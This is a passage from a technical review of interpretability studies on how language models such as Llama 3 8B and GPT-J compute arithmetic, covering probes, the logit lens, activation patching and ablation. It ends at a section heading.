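The operator appeared much later. After the attention of layer 37, the lens returned "+" in 97.6% of the prompts with larger numbers, with an average probability of 0.99. Judging by the lens alone, the operator would seem to reach the last token in the final fifth of the network.

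Baeumel and colleagues intervened on a model as it computed "78 + 62", replacing the attention output of one layer at the last token with the output from "78 − 62". At layer 14, this swap lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30%. Information about the operator therefore reaches the last token by layer 14, and the model uses it, although the lens can't show it until 23 layers later. The information at layer 14 evidently has a form that later components can use but that does not resemble the output vector for "+".

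The answer also appeared late in the lens. For the smaller numbers, the right token began to emerge at layer 26 and ranked first from about layers 32 to 34. For the larger numbers, it emerged around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply again in the final layer. Harder sums thus seem to need more layers, although the researchers note that the model might also solve them differently.

### The order of the operands

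In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) applied both probes and the logit lens to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with 32 layers. Using both methods on one model at the same position makes it easier to compare the layers. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 45+23 = ", and the probes read the vector at the last token, the space after the equals sign. Each probe was a linear classifier with one output per class. Yan trained a separate probe for each layer on 80% of the examples, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over five runs.

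In the first experiment, a probe classified sums of two-digit numbers by what Yan calls formula structure. The three types were a+b (such as 45+23), b+a (23+45) and a+a (66+66), where a is always larger than b. The probe's accuracy on these sums peaked around layer 10. The same probe also worked on sums of four-digit numbers, which it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on those reached nearly 100% by layer 14 and then declined.

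Despite the name, all three types have the same form, a number plus another number. They differ only in whether the first number is larger than, smaller than or equal to the second. The third type barely affects the probe's accuracy, because there are only 90 two-digit numbers to double. The training set contained 72 doubles and 10,000 sums of the other two types, so a probe that ignored doubles could still be right on more than 99% of it.

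A linear probe can compare two numbers by itself, just as it can add them, if the vector contains both of their sizes.

The peak may therefore show only that the sizes of both operands have reached the last token, not that the model has compared them or analysed the formula. The probe's success with four-digit numbers fits this reading, since a direction that represents size could extend to larger numbers. The peak is still evidence about timing, because the probe could not work before attention had moved information about the operands to that token.

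Layer 14 is therefore hardly an early layer. It is the fifteenth of 32 and lies at or after the point where information about the operands begins to reach the last token. The model processes "45" and "23" at their own tokens before this, and a probe at the last token cannot measure that processing directly.

Simple differences can be readable even sooner. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) trained linear probes at particular tokens in prompts containing number sequences. The first difference in the sequence became readable after layer 7 of 32, with an R² above 0.8. But a linear probe can also calculate a difference itself from the two operands. The result is therefore equally compatible with a model that subtracts in the first quarter of its layers and one that has only gathered both numbers in one place.

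### Carries, sums and digits

Yan's remaining probes deal with the calculation and the answer. The table lists how much data they had and when they became accurate.

| Property | Examples | Chance | Accuracy begins to rise | Accuracy is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry from the ones, tens or hundreds | 1,000 for each place | 50% | layer 14 | nearly 100% at layer 19 |
| Sum, within a range of ten numbers | 4,000 for each range | 10% | layer 8, more steeply at layer 16 | nearly 100% from layer 19 |
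| Single digits of a three-digit sum | 1,000 | 10% | middle layers | after layer 28 |

The sum probe is the most convincing of these. Its options were ten neighbouring numbers, such as 500 to 509, that differ only in their last digit, so knowing the rough size of the operands doesn't help. A linear probe also can't easily add last digits if they lie on a circle, since adding two angles takes a multiplication. The jump in accuracy between layers 16 and 19 therefore probably comes from a change in the model, not just from the probe doing the sum itself.

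This timing agrees with the experiment by Feucht and colleagues, who located the addition in the MLP of layer 18 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Their evidence came from changing the model's vectors, so it does not have the weaknesses of a probe. Yan found the same pattern for all five ranges of sums between 500 and 909. This differs from the delay for larger numbers in GPT-NeoX-20B, but Yan's ranges all contain three-digit sums and may be too similar in difficulty to show such a delay.

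Carries are easier for a probe to work out. The ones column produces a carry when the operands' last digits add up to 10 or more, and a linear probe can test this if it can read both digits. Kumar and colleagues had a related problem at the equals sign, where the geometric shapes they had found for carries and answer digits failed, in all 217 cases, their test of whether a shape belonged to that quantity rather than a related one. This partly follows from arithmetic, because the operands' digits determine the carries. A successful carry probe is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the model calculates carries the way schoolchildren do.

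Yan describes the model as first calculating and then, after about layer 25, forming a more abstract representation of the result's digits. The second step is doubtful because the sum probe can already identify the final digit of a number between 500 and 509 at layer 19. If that digit is available there, it is unclear why a separate probe for the ones digit doesn't succeed until layer 28.

The amount of training data is one possible reason. The sum probe had about 3,200 training examples in each range, while the digit probe had about 800 for a vector with 4,096 entries. With so few examples, a probe can fit its training set perfectly and still do badly on new sums. The digit probe also had to recognize a 7 in both 347 and 817, while the sum probe worked within one narrow range. Training both probes on the same number of problems would show whether the model really develops the digits later.

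A digit probe trained on addition also worked to some extent on other operations, but the paper gives two different sets of accuracy figures. In one passage, accuracy is above 80% for the hundreds digit in multiplication and 60% to 70% in subtraction. In another, accuracy is nearly 90% for both operations and slightly higher for subtraction.

Yan used the logit lens on 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers to find the first layer at which the right answer ranked highest. This layer was between 23 and 31 for every sum. Yan gives the peak as layer 30, with 45.4% of the sums, in the results section, but as layer 28 in the analysis. Either way, a trained probe can read the sum several layers before it can be read with the lens. Yan acknowledges that these results do not show whether the model uses the carries or the other quantities.

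### The same sum in symbols, code and word problems

If early layers translate different notations into a common form, the answer should become readable at a similar depth however the problem is phrased. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests this on three base models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, by presenting the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The word problems describe situations in ordinary language, so they differ from a sum written in words, such as "ten plus five".

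For each model and form, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the answer, a number from 0 to 999, from the vector at the last token. Each probe covered all four basic operations and used about 8,000 to 10,000 problems that the model had solved correctly. They defined the onset as the first layer where accuracy on held-out problems exceeded 50%.

| Model | Total layers | Onset in all three forms | Best accuracy, symbols | Best accuracy, code | Best accuracy, word problems |
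|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 19 | 92.4% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 18 | 89.1% | 96.4% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 14 | 73.3% | 78.4% | 69.5% |

The onset did not depend on the form of the sum in any of the three models. The onset for Llama 3 8B, layer 19, also matches Yan's result for the instruction-tuned version. Accuracy is high for a probe with nearly 1,000 possible answers and typically fewer than ten examples of each. With more examples, the probe might have crossed 50% accuracy at a somewhat earlier layer, so the onset is best treated as an upper limit on the layer where the answer becomes readable.

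The answer becomes readable very late in the smallest model, relative to its depth. Layer 14 is the second-to-last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, while Llama 3 8B has 12 more layers after layer 19. A statement such as "the answer appears about 60% of the way through" therefore doesn't generalize from one model to another.

### Repairing errors with late neurons

Even with an identical onset, the model might calculate the answer differently for symbols, code and word problems. Naganna and colleagues therefore searched the MLPs from layer 16 onwards for neurons that affect the answer in all three formats. For each format, they used a fast approximation of activation patching to select 2,000 candidates in each layer, then patched those individually and kept the 200 most important. The overlap between the three lists was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

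To test whether these shared neurons are enough for the calculation, the researchers replaced all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards with their average activations. They measured faithfulness as

F = (n_shared − n_ablated) / (n_full − n_ablated)

- n is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 when the right answer ranks first.
- n_shared is this value when only the shared neurons remain active in the late MLPs.
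- n_ablated is the value after mean ablation of all attention heads and MLP neurons.
- n_full is the value for the intact model.

For addition and subtraction, circuits of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer were nearly as faithful as the full model. Averaging out the shared neurons made faithfulness drop rapidly, while averaging out the same number of random neurons had little effect.

One experiment used problems that Llama 3 8B solves in one form but gets wrong in another. For example, it might solve 247 + 385 as code but fail when the same sum appears in symbols. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer at the last token from the successful run into the failed one repaired more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Transfers from word problems to symbols worked about as well for addition. Copying activations from the same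 number of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each form. The repair is good evidence that a late part of the model can produce the right answer for all three forms. It is less clear what went wrong in the failed runs. The successful and failed runs have the same operands and the same correct answer, so the copied activations may already represent 632. If so, the swap could supply the answer regardless of what the earlier layers of the failed run did. This is plausible because about four fifths of the pattern labels that the researchers assigned to shared neurons in symbolic addition concern the result, such as its size or last digit, rather than the operands.

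The result does suggest where to look for the cause. A neuron's activation depends only on its input and its weights, and the weights are the same in both runs, so if the shared neurons have the wrong activations for 247 + 385 in symbols, they must have received a different input. An early layer may have represented an operand badly, or attention may have moved the wrong information to the last token. An error in one shared neuron's layer could also affect shared neurons in later layers.

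The study does not distinguish between these possibilities because it leaves attention and the first 16 layers intact. The researchers chose to start at layer 16 after the probes had shown where the answer becomes readable. They leave to later research whether attention works the same way in all three forms. One could address this question by copying vectors at the operands' tokens, layer by layer, from the successful run into the failed one. If copying them at layer 3 repaired the failed run, for instance, that run must have lacked something that the successful run already had at the operands by then.

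### One answer, four kinds of probe

All the layer numbers above also depend on the formula that researchers choose for the probe. Sun and colleagues compared four formulas on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Each had to predict the first digit of the model's own answer to a three-digit sum from the vector x at the equals sign. They used 800 sums, with 100 for each of the digits from 2 to 9. The linear probe predicts a single number with the usual formula, w·x + b, and rounds it. The circular probe reads two numbers from the vector, treats them as coordinates on a plane and converts the angle into a digit:

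ŷ = (10/2π) · atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x)

- w₁ and w₂ are learned weights.
- atan2 returns the angle of the point with these two coordinates, from 0 to just under 2π.
- ŷ is the predicted digit, so a full turn corresponds to ten digits.

The other two probes were classifiers, which score each digit and choose the one with the highest score. One was a logistic regression, with a separate set of weights for each digit, and the other had an additional layer of 512 units. The circular probe and both classifiers became more accurate with depth and levelled off at around 92% in the last four or five layers. The linear probe's accuracy was low in every layer.

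We can see why by imagining that the digits lie exactly on a circle, 36° apart, and that the vector contains nothing else. The linear formula can only measure how far a point lies in one direction. When fitted to the digits 2 to 9, it returns 7.75 for both 7 and 9, because both are equally far along the best direction. The digits 2 and 4 also get the same value as each other. Even without noise, the formula gets only four of the eight digits right.

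Logistic regression is also linear in the vector, but it avoids this problem because it can use a different direction for each digit. Each digit on the circle lies further along its own direction than any other digit does. The evidence that the digits form a circle comes from the circular probe, which does as well as logistic regression with only two sets of weights. The success of logistic regression doesn't show this, since it would also work if the digits lay in ten unrelated places.

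The circular probe did less well in a harder test. Sun and colleagues trained the probes on plain sums of numbers with three to five digits, then applied them to solutions that the model wrote in its own words. In each probe's best layer, logistic regression identified the first digit of the model's result 87% of the time, the larger classifier 85% and the circular probe 66%. The linear probe was right only 3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Someone who tried only the linear probe would have concluded that Gemma's vectors contain no usable information about the digit, even in the last layer, just before the model writes it.

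## Tracing the operands from their own tokens to the last token

A probe at the equals sign can show that information about the operands is present there, but not which components moved it. To find out, researchers change the activations of different components and measure the effect on the model's answer. Stolfo and colleagues did this in 2023, in what they believed was the first such study of arithmetic.

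### Swapping activations between two questions

Their main model was GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Each prompt began with two solved examples, followed by a question in one of six wordings, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" or simply "11 + 7 =". For each operator and wording, the researchers drew 50 pairs of questions with different operands. For one such pair, the procedure is:

1. Run "How much is 10 plus 5?" and save the output of every attention block and every MLP at every position.
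2. Run "How much is 4 plus 3?" and record the probabilities of 15 and 7.
3. Run "How much is 4 plus 3?" again, but replace one output, such as that of the layer 0 MLP at "4", with the saved output from the same layer and position.
4. Measure how much the probabilities of 15 and 7 have changed.

They call the result the indirect effect of the component:

IE = ½ · [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

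- r is the answer to the question that supplies the activation, here 15.
- r′ is the answer to the question that receives it, here 7.
- P is a probability before the swap and P\* the same probability after it.

Suppose the swap raises the probability of 15 from 0.02 to 0.05 and lowers that of 7 from 0.60 to 0.40. The term for 15 is then 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, the term for 7 is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, and the indirect effect is their average, 1.0. Most of the effect comes from 15, although the probability of 7 changed far more in absolute terms. Because this measure can exaggerate changes in very unlikely answers, the researchers repeated the analysis with differences in log probability, and the same components stood out.

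The largest effects in GPT-J occurred in these places:

- the MLP of the first layer, at the tokens of both operands
- attention at the last token, in layers 11 to 18
- the MLPs at the last token, around layer 20

Stolfo and colleagues had expected the effect at the operand tokens, because those are the tokens that differ between the two questions. The swap leaves the embedding of "4" in the residual stream and replaces only what the first MLP adds to it, so it would hardly matter if later layers read the number mainly from the embedding. GPT-J evidently relies on what the MLP adds, which fits the finding that a helix describes its number vectors much better after layer 0 than before.

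The measure probably understates the effect of changing a single operand. Moving everything about the 10 to the position of "4" would give 10 + 3, so the answer should be 13. The formula includes only the answers 15 and 7, so it captures the drop in 7 but not the rise in 13.

No MLP in layers 1 to 10 is among the main sites at the operand tokens. These layers may still contribute there, since the researchers swapped one MLP at a time. If ten layers each changed the vector slightly, each swap would have a small effect.

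### Separating the operands from the answer

A component with a strong effect at the last token may carry the operands, or it may already carry the answer. To distinguish these cases, Stolfo and colleagues paired questions with the same answer, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18, which both equal 32. Swapping a component between the two questions should change nothing if it holds only the answer, but should disrupt the model's prediction if it holds an operand, because the model then has a mixture of the two questions.

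The first-layer MLPs at the operand tokens kept their strong effect. Attention at the last token also behaved much as before, and its effect was largest at layer 13 in both versions. But the MLPs around layer 20 lost most of their effect. This is good evidence that attention brings the operands to the last token and that the later MLPs turn them into an answer.

To compare models, the researchers computed the late MLPs' share of the total effect:

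share = Σ_late log(IE + 1) / Σ_all log(IE + 1)

The upper sum covers the MLPs in the second half of the network at the last token, and the lower sum covers every MLP at every position.

| Model | Different answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The formula itself may account for part of the drop. When r and r′ are the same number, it simplifies to

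IE = (P\* − P)² / (2 · P · P\*)

This squares the change in probability, which shrinks small effects more than large ones. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.60 to 0.50, that fall contributes 0.10 to the indirect effect when the answers differ, but the whole effect is only 0.017 when they are the same. The late MLPs could lose some of their share for this reason alone. The measure based on log probabilities doesn't square the change, and Stolfo and colleagues report that it led to the same conclusions, so the contrast is probably real, but the percentages shouldn't be taken too literally.

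The peak among the late MLPs also moved, from layers 19–20 when the answers differed to layers 14–18 when they were the same. Swaps at layers 19 and 20 were more likely to produce the intended answer, while swaps at layers 14–17 more often turned a right answer into a wrong one. This fits the account by Kantamneni and Tegmark, in which the MLPs in layers 14–18 combine the operands. A swap there mixes partial results for 25 and 7 with partial results for 14 and 18.

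The late MLPs matter much less when the model only has to repeat a number. Their share was 8.7% on questions such as "Paul has 5 apples and 3 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" and 4.2% on factual questions about topics such as capitals and birthplaces.

The researchers also gave Pythia 2.8B sums with three operands, which it almost never solved. The early MLPs at the operand tokens still had a clear effect on its output, but at the last token only the last layer's MLP did. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.9% to 39.7%, and the middle-to-late MLPs at the last token then had a clear effect. Early processing of the numbers was evidently not enough to solve the problem without this later step.

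### Operators and number words

To trace the operator, Stolfo and colleagues kept the operands and changed one word, for example from "sum" to "product" in a question about 11 and 7. The effects were again strong in early MLPs, in attention at the last token and in the late MLPs, whose share was 31.4%. For all four operators, the effect of the operands at the last token peaked in the MLPs of layers 19 and 20, so GPT-J seems to use the same late layers for each.

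The location of the early operator effect is less clear. The paper's main text places it at the operator's token, while the appendix places it at the operand tokens. Both are possible. In "the sum of 11 and 7", the operator comes first, so attention can carry information about it to both operands before anything reaches the last token. In "11 plus 7", only the second operand can receive that information. An average over both kinds of wording can't show whether the information goes directly from the operator to the last token.

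One version of the experiment, especially close to "ten plus five", replaced the numerals with the words from "one" to "twenty", the range in which each word is a single token for GPT-J. The model solved 95.5% of these additions, compared with 69.3% of those in numerals, probably because the range of possible answers was much smaller. The late MLPs' share was 27.8% when the answers differed and 4.5% when they were the same. GPT-J therefore appears to process number words by broadly the same route as numerals.

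The model also uses some of the same components for words and numerals. For layer 19, Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 entries of the MLP's output by their effect on the answer and compared the top 400 for different tasks, again with numerals restricted to 1 to 20. Two random rankings would share about 10% of their top entries. Sums and the questions about Paul's belongings shared 22% to 23%, and words and numerals shared 50%. The other half may differ between words and numerals because the model has to write "fifteen" in one case and "15" in the other.

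### The heads that copy each token in Llama 3 8B

Stolfo and colleagues swapped the output of a whole attention layer, which combines all its heads. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested each head separately in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. Their prompts were bare expressions in numerals, such as "226 - 68 =", with no solved examples. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly, and took the replacement activations from other expressions chosen at random, such as "21 + 17 =".

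The broad pattern matched the one in GPT-J. The first MLP had a strong effect at the operands and the operator, and the middle and late MLPs did at the equals sign. Only a few of the model's 1,024 attention heads mattered. To check how many heads the model needs, the researchers kept all the MLPs and a subset of the heads, and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They measured faithfulness with the formula that Naganna and colleagues later used, in which a model with every component averaged out scores 0 and the intact model scores 1.

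Six heads gave a faithfulness of 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction and 0.96 for division. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. Three heads belong to the selection for every operator, and each of them attends from the equals sign to a single earlier token:

| Token | Layer | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 | 2 |
| Second operand | 15 | 13 |
| First operand | 16 | 21 |

In "10 + 5 =", information about the plus sign can therefore reach the equals sign thirteen layers before information about the 5 does. During those layers, the equals sign's vector can represent that the problem is an addition without representing which numbers to add.

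The model does not need to compute the sum at "5", although it could have done so by layer 15. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by blocking all earlier attention into the token that each head reads from. For the second operand, this stops anything from "10" or "+" reaching "5" before the head copies its vector. The model's performance did not suffer. Probes for the answer also failed at every position except the equals sign, where they became accurate from layer 16.

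The experiment supports the claim that the model doesn't need any information a copied vector may contain beyond what it holds about its own token. This is slightly weaker than the researchers' conclusion that each copied vector contains information only about its own token. A vector at "5" could still hold traces of the 10 that the answer does not depend on.

Nikankin and colleagues' analysis of the first MLP gives an idea of what the early layers add to an operand. No important attention head moves information between the operands and the operator before this MLP, so its output at "10" depends almost entirely on that token. They call this output an "effective embedding", a revised version of the vector from the embedding table. They ran the numbers from 0 to 300 through the model and recorded which ones activated each important neuron. Neuron 8969 responds to numbers that end in 8, neuron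 7101 to numbers above 100, and neuron 6206 to numbers near 17 or 170.

The first of these three neurons responds to a digit, the second to a size, and the third to two numbers of very different size that begin with the same digits. About 1% of the neurons in this MLP were enough for high faithfulness, even when the researchers also kept only the top 1% in each later MLP. A small part of layer 0 therefore seems to supply most of the numerical detail that the later layers need.

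Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, studied Llama 2 7B and 13B with sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to". Here too, only a few heads, fewer than 5%, had a significant effect, and these attended mainly to the operands and the operator. Averaging out the key heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by around 70%.

However, Zhang and colleagues' replacement prompts changed the operator and kept the numbers, as in "42 nothing 34 is equal to". A head that always copies the 42 produces nearly the same output in both sentences, so this method would miss it. The heads they found must respond to the word "plus". These heads may carry the operator, or attend to the numbers only when the prompt is a calculation. If Llama 2 also moves the operator to the last token early, as Llama 3 8B does, later heads could fetch the operands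 in response to it, but nobody has tested this explanation.

### When the operands arrive in different models

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified the layers at which the operands reach the last token in four models. They used three-digit additions and subtractions without carries, each preceded by one solved example, and changed only one operand at a time. For example, they might run "347 + 231 =" but replace one layer's attention output at the last token with that layer's output from "612 + 231 =". If the probability of 843 then rises sharply and that of 578 falls, that layer must have brought the first operand to the last token.

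In Llama 3 8B, the first operand reached the last token at layer 16 and the second at layer 15. Nikankin and colleagues had identified two heads at these same layers using different prompts, and Mamidanna and colleagues found these layers necessary for transferring information in this model. Neither *Modular Arithmetic* nor *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* explains why the second operand arrives first.

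The table combines these results with those for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. The GPT-NeoX-20B results come from a separate study by Baeumel and colleagues of how numbers appear in the logit lens. All the figures come from swapping attention outputs at the last token. I calculated the last column by dividing the number of layers before the earliest arrival by the total number of layers.

| Model | Total layers | First operand arrives | Second operand arrives | Share of layers before arrival |
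|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (numbered from 1) | 44 | 12 to 19 | 12 to 19 | 25% |
| GPT-J | 28 | 11 to 18 | 11 to 18 | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 16 | 15 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 39 | 39 | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 17 (19 in subtraction) | 17 | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 28 | 28 | 67% |

The ranges for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B cover all the layers with a clear effect, while the single figures mark the layer where the effect becomes strong, so small differences between rows mean little. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for instance, place most of GPT-J's operand heads in layers 9 to 14. The table still shows that the early layers don't end at the same layer in every model. Layer 14 comes before the operands arrive in Llama 3 8B, but it is in the middle of the transfer in GPT-J.

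Gemma 2 9B, the outlier, splits numbers into digits and writes its answer one digit at a time, so at the equals sign it has to produce only the first digit of the result. Its task therefore differs from that of the other models, but the experiment doesn't show whether this difference causes the late arrival. In subtraction, swapping the first operand at layer 28 had a minimal effect.

Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer with probes almost as soon as the operands reached the last token, starting at layer 16 in the 8B Llama 3 model and layer 39 in the 70B model.

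### Operands that the logit lens misses

In GPT-NeoX-20B, Baeumel and colleagues also looked for the operands with the logit lens. Numbers begin to rank highly around layer 9, but the operands themselves tend to appear much later. In sums with larger numbers, the first operand was the top-ranked token after at least one attention step in 49% of cases, at layer 21.4 on average, and the second was in 45% of cases, at layer 21.0 on average. Neither appeared among the top tokens after any MLP.

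The swaps in the same study suggest that the transfer happens earlier, in layers 12 to 19. As with the operator, the model can use the information before the lens makes it visible.

In 64% of cases, only one of the two operands reached the top rank. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model works like a function, with one operand arriving explicitly as the argument while the other is less visible and gradually becomes the result. But the lens may simply miss some operands. If the 64% refers to all the sums, the three percentages imply that both operands reached the top rank in only about 15% of them. The model solved 79%, so in most of the sums it solved, at least one operand never reached the top rank in the lens.

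GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12% of sums with three operands, and in 62% of cases the lens showed no more than one operand. The researchers take this as a sign that too little information reached the last token. But by the same count, the lens showed no more than one operand in about 85% of the two-operand sums, most of which the model solved, so a missing operand in the lens is poor evidence of why the model failed.

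Having the operands at the last token is also not enough for a model to add them. GPT-2 XL solved none of the larger additions, even though its operands appeared in the lens at that token.

### What the late neurons do with the operands

Nikankin and colleagues found that once the operands reach the last token in Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each MLP from layer 16 onwards are enough to produce the right answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. In subtraction, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. For "226 - 68 =", it raises the logit of 158 but also those of nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to the result's last digit or its remainder after division, and all these neurons together can make 158 the most likely answer.

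Some neurons respond to only one operand. For example, neuron 10226 in layer 16 is active in additions when an operand is small. Such neurons often don't directly promote plausible answers, and the researchers think the neurons supply information to later layers.

To label a neuron, the researchers compared all the prompts that fit a rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", with the same number of prompts to which the neuron contributed most. If the two sets overlapped by at least 60%, they labeled the neuron with that rule. They labeled 91% of the important neurons this way. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because having many possible ranges, remainders and digit patterns to try makes it easier to find a match.

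Switching neurons off is a better test. Switching off all the neurons with a given label lowered accuracy on prompts that fit that label's rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually lowered it less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each contribute a little, rather than a general algorithm.

This conclusion may depend on how one describes the neurons. A neuron that responds to numbers with a remainder of 2 after division by 5 could be reading a position on the helix's period-5 circle. The rules could therefore be parts of a more orderly calculation.

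*Modular Arithmetic* proposes one such order, in which separate groups of neurons handle the ones, tens and hundreds. To find the groups, Baeumel and colleagues computed a Fisher score for each neuron and each place:

F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

- c is a pair of digits in that place, such as 3 and 6 in the ones place of 123 + 456.
- n_c is the number of prompts with this pair.
- μ_c is the neuron's average activation on those prompts, and σ_c² is the variance of its activation on them.
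- μ is its average activation on all prompts.

A high score means the neuron's activation depends strongly on the two digits in that place and little on the rest of the sum. The researchers then transferred the activations of one group from one sum to another. For example, copying the ones group's activations from 123 + 562 = 685 into 123 + 456 = 579 should change the model's answer to 575. When they changed the second operand in additions, Llama 3 8B gave the intended answer in 51% of cases for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. These figures are for the best of several score thresholds, so they are somewhat favourable.

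Carries seem to take a different route. Copying the ones group from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231 should change the answer from 578 to 582 if the group also transmits the carry from 7 + 5, and to 572 if it transmits only the last digit. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the copy changed the last digit without adding the carry.

Together, the groups contain about 60% of the neurons in the relevant MLPs of Llama 3 8B, far more than Nikankin and colleagues needed. The Fisher score selects every neuron that responds to the digits, whether or not it affects the answer, while Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer.

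Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the simple rules are fragments of these digit groups. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group, and one for even results belongs to the ones group. They base this on a small, informal inspection of the highest-scoring neurons. The idea fits some rules less well, since a neuron for results between 150 and 180 has to respond to both the hundreds and the tens.

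## How long tokens can go without exchanging information: an ablation of Llama 3 8B

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the heads that carry the operands to the last token are in layers 15 and 16. But attention connects the tokens from layer 0 onwards, so information about the 10 could reach the "5" token much earlier, and later layers could build on the combination. Mamidanna and colleagues tested how much of this early exchange the model needs by removing as much as they could while keeping the answers correct.

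### Averaging out the other numbers

Their main tool is a form of mean ablation called context-aware mean ablation, or CAMA. It replaces the vector at position t after the first L layers with an average:

x̃(t) = E[m(x′, t, L)], where x′ has the same token as the original prompt at position t

- x′ is a random prompt for the same task. It has the same operators and equals sign as the original, but different operands.
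- m(x′, t, L) is the vector at position t after L layers when the model reads x′.
- E is the average over many such prompts.

The causal mask keeps later tokens from affecting position t, so each prompt in the average can stop there. For "10+5=", the replacements look like this:

| Position | Text to average over | What the average keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | everything | nothing |
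| + | 37+, 82+, 4+ | a plus sign after some number | the 10 |
| 5 | 37+5, 82+5, 4+5 | a 5 that someone is adding to a number | the 10 |
| = | 37+61=, 82+9=, 4+75= | the end of an addition of two numbers | the 10 and the 5 |

Only the start token comes before "10", so every prompt gives the same vector there and the replacement changes nothing. The "5" token also keeps what the layers have added about the number 5. Mamidanna and colleagues call these the waiting layers, but only the exchange of information between the operands is delayed. The first MLP, for instance, still processes each operand as usual.

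The experiment can't show when information about the operator has to reach the last token. The average at "=" comes only from additions, so it can differ from the average for subtractions, and the last token may contain information about the operator from the start. Nikankin and colleagues found a head important for processing the operator as early as layer 2.

### Fifteen layers of waiting and two of transfer

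The researchers developed their method on sums of three numbers between 0 and 100, such as "42 + 20 + 15 = ", where the last token is the space after the equals sign. Llama 3 8B solves 99.4% of these. They measured faithfulness as

F = P(reduced model is right | full model is right)

This is the share of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model also gets right. Nikankin and colleagues used a measure based on logits, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

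The search for a minimal model had three steps:

1. They applied CAMA to the first L layers and increased L. Faithfulness stayed high up to L = 15, which covers layers 0 to 14, and collapsed at L = 16.
2. They kept these 15 layers as they were and restricted attention from layer 15 onwards. The last token could still attend to everything, but every other token could attend only to itself and the start token. Performance did not suffer.
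3. They restricted the last token in the same way, starting with the final layer and working backwards. It had to attend to the other tokens in layers 15 and 16 only.

One passage in the paper counts 14 waiting layers, but its figure shows 15. Either way, the tokens can go without information about each other's numbers for almost half the network, and two layers are then enough to transfer it. From layer 17 onwards, the model finishes the sum using only the last token.

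For steps 2 and 3, the researchers used what they call attention-based peeking, which sets the attention scores of all forbidden tokens to minus infinity, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. They always left the start token available because many heads put most of their attention weight on it when they have little to copy. Without it, a token that may attend only to itself would have to put all its weight on itself, which would probably add a lot of unwanted material to its vector.

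The researchers then applied the same reduced model, with the same layers, to seven other tasks and to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Llama 3: full model's accuracy | Llama 3: faithfulness | Llama 3.1: full model's accuracy | Llama 3.1: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
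| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |

The reduced model's low score for A − B + C in Llama 3 probably doesn't undermine the finding. The full model solves fewer than a third of these problems, and Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that it has no consistent method for them. Llama 3.1 solves nearly all of them, and its reduced version does almost as well.

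Oddly, the reduced model does worse on A + B than on A + B + C. For sums like "10+5=", it loses about 15% of the right answers in Llama 3 and 23% in Llama 3.1. The format may be responsible, since the two-number prompts contain no spaces and end in a bare equals sign. When the researchers phrased the same additions as sentences, it lost none. Multiplication is the clearest case of a task that needs more than these routes.

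### The heads in layers 15 and 16

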